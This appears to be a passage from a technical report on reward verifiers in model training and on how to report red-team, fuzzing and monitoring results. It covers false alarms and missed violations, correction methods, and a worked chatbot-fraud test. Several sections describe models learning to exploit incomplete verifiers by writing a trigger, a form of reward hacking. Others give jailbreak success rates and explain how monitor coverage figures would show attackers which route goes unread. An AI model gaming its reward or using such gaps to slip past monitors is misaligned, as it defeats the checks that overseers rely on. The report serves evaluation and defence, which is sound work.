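Most of that gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems with hard-to-check answers, where one model improved from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, that model gained an average of only 0.2 points and the other gained 1.6. A second check is therefore most useful when answers to the training problems can be written in many ways.

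Rechecking can also introduce missed violations. Suppose the rules reject 40% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. Adding a second check that corrects 90% of the false alarms but accepts 5% of wrong answers raises J from 0.6 to 0.91. But if 20% of the model's answers are right, about one in six rewards now goes to a wrong answer, and the model may learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the second check accepts. Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's missed-violation rate. Where possible, the second check should also be a sound one, such as a program that proves two formulas equal.

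### Proofs, disproofs and unresolved answers

If a verifier searches for both proofs and disproofs, as a prover run alongside a fuzzer does, the developer can reward proven answers, give disproven ones no reward and leave unresolved ones out of the group. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with limited or unreliable labels, includes options to leave out whole problems, give doubtful ones less weight or correct their labels.

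Leaving out unresolved answers works only if the verifier can disprove some answers. If it finds only proofs, every remaining answer has a reward of 1 and all the advantages are zero.

Suppose 20% of answers are right, and the verifier proves 60% of the right ones and disproves 60% of the wrong ones. About 64% of groups of eight answers then contain at least one proven and one disproven answer. Counting unresolved answers as wrong would leave the share of groups useful for training about the same, but would penalise the 40% of right answers that the verifier couldn't prove.

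Disproofs may be useful for training even when proofs are rare. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* found that training a model only to make wrong answers less likely often matched or beat standard methods on mathematics. Every answer in that experiment was labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't show how well training would work if only some of the wrong answers were disproved.

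The extra search takes more computation. Leaving out unresolved answers is also risky because, if the verifier can disprove only simple mistakes, training removes those without penalizing complicated ones. Developers should therefore track the share of unresolved answers throughout training and check a sample of them by hand.

The evidence on leaving cases out is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving out answers cut off by a length limit helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers a verifier accepted were correct. Using that verifier to adjust the weight of each answer's vote improved training, but using it to choose which answers to keep did harm.

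Formal proofs gave better results in a study that trained models without reference answers. The study used the model's most common answer as the reference if it passed a check by a Lean prover. One model trained this way reached an average accuracy of 35.40%, compared with 35.56% when trained on the true answers. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed the check were right, because the translation into a formal statement could be wrong.

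### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows *a* and *m* can replace each reward *r* with (*r* − *m*)/J. On average, a right answer then earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. But when J is 0.1, the correction makes the random variation in the rewards ten times as large. The developer has to apply the correction after the group calculation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation and would otherwise cancel it.

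Cai and colleagues also developed a correction that needs only the false-alarm rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when false alarms depended on format. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

These corrections assume that every right answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. In a study where the reference answers were the model's own common mistakes, the correction failed even when it was given the true error rates. It also can't restore a training signal in a subject where the verifier rejects everything, and no one has published a test of either correction against verifier errors that the model learns to trigger.

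An exact verifier that takes too much computation to run at every training step can still help. Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, and most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept writing the trigger and learned to give right answers alongside it, so they could still exploit the incomplete verifier if the exact checks stopped.

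## Reporting the search and its result

A team that searches for a fault and finds none often reports just that, for instance as "no harmful outputs were observed". Readers can't tell from this whether the team tried 50 prompts or 50,000, or whether its search would have caught a harmful output at all. A useful report gives them the figures they need to judge the evidence for themselves. This form works for motion planners, fuzzers and red teams and, with small changes, for monitors:

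| Field | What to write |
| --- | --- |
| Claim tested | The system and version, the conditions of use and what counts as a failure |
| Witness sought | A safety witness, a violation witness or both, and how the team checks one |
| Model and assumptions | The simulator or specification, settings, tools and permissions, and anything changed for the test |
| Search method and version | Software versions, configuration, the source of the starting inputs or prompts, and what the searcher could see |
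| Budget planned and spent | Both figures, in attempts, tokens or hours, with the results at several points along the way |
| Stopping rule | The rule chosen beforehand, and whether the team kept to it |
| Independent trials | What counts as one trial, how many there were and what they had in common |
| Verdicts | Whole numbers for proven safe, proven unsafe and unresolved |
| Detection on known cases | How many known witnesses the search found, out of how many |
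| False alarms on known safe cases | How many safe cases the check failed to pass or wrongly reported as faulty, out of how many |
| Claim supported | The strongest statement these figures justify, with its confidence level |

Each item under test gets one verdict, however many trials it takes. A planner that checks thousands of moves gives a verdict on each one. A red team that sends 520 prompts to test one claim about one model gives only one verdict, which is "unresolved" if the team finds nothing.

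### Where the fields come from

Many of the fields come from Kaur, whose template for red-team results has 22 entries and is meant to be completed once for each model and type of harm. It includes the number of harmful results and the number of trials, both given as exact integers and counted in the same unit. It also includes the smallest effect the test was designed to detect, chosen in advance, and the positive control used to measure any detection rate. A laboratory may not have the data for a detection rate when it runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had no confirmed case of sabotage to test its search on, so Kaur is too optimistic in saying that a laboratory already holds all the necessary data at that point.

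The budget fields follow Ulurmak and Kurban, who recommend reporting success at a series of attempt counts, along with how varied the attempts were and what the team did after an early success. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest why one count isn't enough. Attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time within 100. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99.4% of the time, so nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first. (The two figures may also come from different test set-ups.)

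They also want a report to state what the attacker could see or change, how the judge scored partial compliance, and how often the system refused harmless requests. An exact definition of success isn't enough, because it may not capture harm. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a team could define a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly.

The two fields on known cases come from Gupta and Joshi. Under their protocol for training with verifiers, researchers report both error rates, with a margin of error, measured on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. One verifier in their survey, which worked without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so a rate measured once, on old outputs, can be badly out of date. Researchers also report the verifier's configuration.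 In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, each written in a different but equivalent form.

Fuzzing researchers learned from their own mistakes to repeat trials and document starting inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared AFL with a newer version, AFLFast. In single runs on one program, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast found around 800. The ranking reversed when each was run 30 times, with medians of about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Starting from a small real file instead of an empty one cut AFLFast's crashes on that program from more than 1,000 to 24.

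Running time also affected the results. On the image converter gif2png, AFL found no crashes in the first 13 hours but had found 39 crashing inputs after 24, so a team that stopped after 12 hours would have reported none. Klees and colleagues recommend running for at least 24 hours or giving a reason for a shorter run. They also recommend doing multiple runs, using statistical tests, testing on programs with known bugs and recording the starting inputs.

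These guidelines are for researchers who want to show that one fuzzer beats another. A company that fuzzes its own product isn't making a comparison, so it can leave out the significance test. It still needs to report the other items, because they help readers judge how likely the campaign was to find a bug.

### A red-team result in full

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps people commit card fraud. It draws 520 prompts at random from a large pool, sends each one once and gets no harmful replies. Here is the completed form for this invented test:

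| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim tested | Version 4.1, with its normal system prompt, does not give practical help with card fraud |
| Witness sought | A violation witness: a reply that a grading model flags and two fraud experts judge to be useful to a criminal |
| Model and assumptions | Text only, no tools, default settings; users do not adapt their prompts |
| Search method and version | Fixed prompts from a pool of 40,000 written by contractors; grader version 2 |
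| Budget planned and spent | 520 prompts planned and 520 sent, with one reply to each |
| Stopping rule | Send all 520 whatever the results |
| Independent trials | 520 prompts, drawn separately, each in a new conversation |
| Verdicts | 0 proven safe, 0 proven unsafe, 1 unresolved (0 harmful replies in 520) |
| Detection on known cases | Found harm in 20 of 20 repeats on a model trained to help with about 1% of these prompts; the grader flagged 57 of 60 known harmful replies |
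| False alarms on known safe cases | Reported harm in 0 of 20 repeats on a model that refuses all such requests |
| Claim supported | At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.57% of prompts from this pool would get a harmful reply that the grader flags |

The bound in the last row comes from the exact calculation behind the rule of three:

1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057.

Kaur gives the same figure, about one in 174. But the grader missed three of the 60 known cases. If it catches 95% of harmful replies in general, the bound on all harmful replies is 0.57% divided by 0.95, or 0.60%.

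The controls show what the search could detect. Detecting a control in 20 of 20 repeats gives 95% confidence that the search detects a model like that control at least 86% of the time. This result doesn't show how often the search would detect a model that helps with one prompt in 10,000.

The bound gets weaker if the prompts are related. Suppose the contractors wrote the 520 prompts in families of 25, each based on one template. Under Kaur's recommended model for such families, the bound depends on how strongly results within a family are correlated:

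| Correlation within a family | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 13% |

With a correlation of 1, every prompt in a family gets the same result, so the team has effectively tested only about 21 prompts. The team can't tell from a clean run which row applies, because there are no harmful replies to check for clustering. It has to estimate the correlation from a similar run that did produce harmful replies, or publish the bound for several values. If it used a correlation of 0.1, the last field should read: "At 95% confidence, fewer than 1.2% of prompts from this pool would get a harmful reply that the grader flags, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between prompts based on the same template."

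Neither version covers users who rephrase a request after a refusal. The team would need to test that separately, with whole conversations as trials.

### Keeping unresolved cases separate

A warehouse robot's safety filter checks 10,000 proposed moves during a shift. It finds a braking path for 9,600 of them and refuses the other 400. The operator could report that the filter prevented 400 unsafe moves, but the full record might look like this:

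| Verdict | Moves |
| --- | --- |
| Proven safe (the filter found a braking path) | 9,600 |
| Proven unsafe (the robot was too close to a wall to stop) | 15 |
| Unresolved when the robot had to act | 385 |
| Unresolved moves for which a longer search later found a path | 290 |
| Still unresolved | 95 |

Only 15 refusals were certainly justified, and at least 290 were false alarms. If none of the 95 unresolved moves had a safe path, the filter found 9,600 of 9,890 safe paths, or 97.1%. If they all had one, it found 9,600 of 9,985, or 96.1%. The filter's detection probability for that shift was therefore between 96.1% and 97.1%. An engineer could not calculate this range from a report that gave only the total number of refusals.

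The report should also say how many of the 385 searches ran out of time and how many ran out of candidates.

For a fuzzer, a whole campaign counts as one trial, because the inputs within a campaign depend on each other. The reporting form should list the starting files, the sanitizer and the estimated chance that the next input will trigger new behaviour. A crash counts as "proven unsafe" only after someone has reproduced it under realistic conditions.

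A monitor has no witnesses, so its report uses reviewers' decisions instead. Suppose a monitor reads a million sessions and raises 5,000 alarms, and reviewers have time for 400 of them. If they confirm one as harmful and clear the other 399, the report should count one session as harmful, 399 as harmless and 999,600 as unresolved, including every session that raised no alarm. The report should also give the share of all traffic that the monitor reads and the results of the test cases sent through it.

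### How far published reports fall short

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one measured harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine described how the results depended on each other, so readers couldn't make a correction like the one for prompt families. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it provides little evidence about current models because the documents date from 2023 to May 2025.

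Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed newer models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. Seven of the ten models had a published success rate for attacks with a single attempt, but only two had one for 100 attempts, so the survey's 100-attempt figures for the other eight are estimates. Its table of scores marks only one of those eight as an estimate, and readers could easily mistake the other seven for measurements unless they check a second table.

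The problem extends beyond safety testing. The same survey cites a review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Fuzzing shows that published guidelines don't fix this by themselves. Klees and colleagues found problems in all 32 papers they examined. Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers published since 2018:

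| Problem | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| No measure of uncertainty | 73% |
| No statistical test | 63% |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 55% |
| Starting inputs not disclosed | 50% |
| Number of processor cores not stated | 25% |

Some of the tests that researchers did run could not have found a significant difference, however large. The usual test, the Mann–Whitney U test, uses only the order of the results. Three runs each of two fuzzers can fall in 20 orders, and in two of them one fuzzer wins every comparison. Even a complete win would happen by chance 10% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. With four runs each, it would happen 3% of the time. In 15% of the papers, researchers used this test with five runs or fewer.

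Reported finds need checking too. Schloegel and colleagues traced 339 CVEs (public identifiers for software vulnerabilities) that researchers had claimed as discoveries. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. A further 11% were invalid, and the details of the remaining 26% were not yet public. In one case study, a fuzzer reproduced its claimed crashes in one program only when the testers lowered a memory limit. The original researchers had also lowered the limit but had not mentioned it in their paper. Changes like this belong in the report's assumptions field.

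### What official guidance asks for

The main European text is the voluntary code that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission explains that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Companies may also show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

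The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) often calls for companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods, but allows simpler ones if they are enough to rule out a serious risk conclusively. A failed search will rarely meet that standard.

The code also covers elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to bring out everything a model can do. Testers should match the efforts of likely misusers and minimise the risk that a model appears less capable than it is, for instance by adjusting computing budgets, tools, prompts and further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight companies have published. One entry mentions flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These details are more informative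 than a score alone, but they don't give a detection rate.

Under the code, a company reports to the EU's AI Office how it ran and scored its tests and how it elicited the model's abilities. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets only a summary, and the company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. So a regulator may be able to complete most of the form for a model when outside researchers can't.

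The US standards agency, NIST, has so far offered voluntary advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, and said that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests were only beginning to emerge. A companion report, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to separate a language model's ability from the difficulty of individual questions. On data from 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, this approach correctly estimated how the models would do beyond the exact questions tested, and measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

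That approach suits ordinary benchmarks, where models get some questions right and some wrong. If all 520 replies are harmless, the team can't estimate differences in difficulty from the data, so it again has to use outside information or state an assumption.

Best-practice guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has a similar gap. It does not cover red-team testing, the testing of AI agents or the interpretation of results, though it refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents. A red team that follows it would still have to decide how to interpret a search that finds no problems.

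### Reporting without helping attackers

Developers have good reasons to keep part of a test private. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others, and a published test set can end up in training data, which lets later models do well from memory. However, Ulurmak and Kurban point out that outsiders can't audit private test questions. They suggest combining a stable set of questions with new hidden ones and publishing some of them after use.

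A team can publish most of the form without revealing its methods. An attacker would not learn how to write a successful prompt from reading that the team sent 520 prompts once each, found no harm and detected a control in 20 of 20 repeats. The stopping rule, the planned budget and the number of unresolved cases would not reveal this either.

The argument that publishing detection rates is harmless holds for overall rates, but more detailed figures can help attackers. If a company announces that its monitor reads only 0.2% of a certain kind of traffic, an attacker knows which route to use. A table showing that the monitor catches 99% of direct requests but only 40% of those split across several messages would be equally useful to them.

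A company could publish its search's overall detection rate and give the breakdown by attack type to a regulator or outside tester, who could then publicly confirm that the two agree. Kaur proposes a similar arrangement for test prompts, in which independent bodies keep hidden sets under controlled access. Because an overall rate can hide a type of attack that the search usually misses, the regulator or tester should also say whether the rate for any type falls below an agreed minimum, without naming the type.

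A developer that withholds even the number of trials is harder to defend, because readers can't tell whether it searched thoroughly with secret methods or tried 50 prompts in an afternoon. Developers with weak tests benefit most from this uncertainty.
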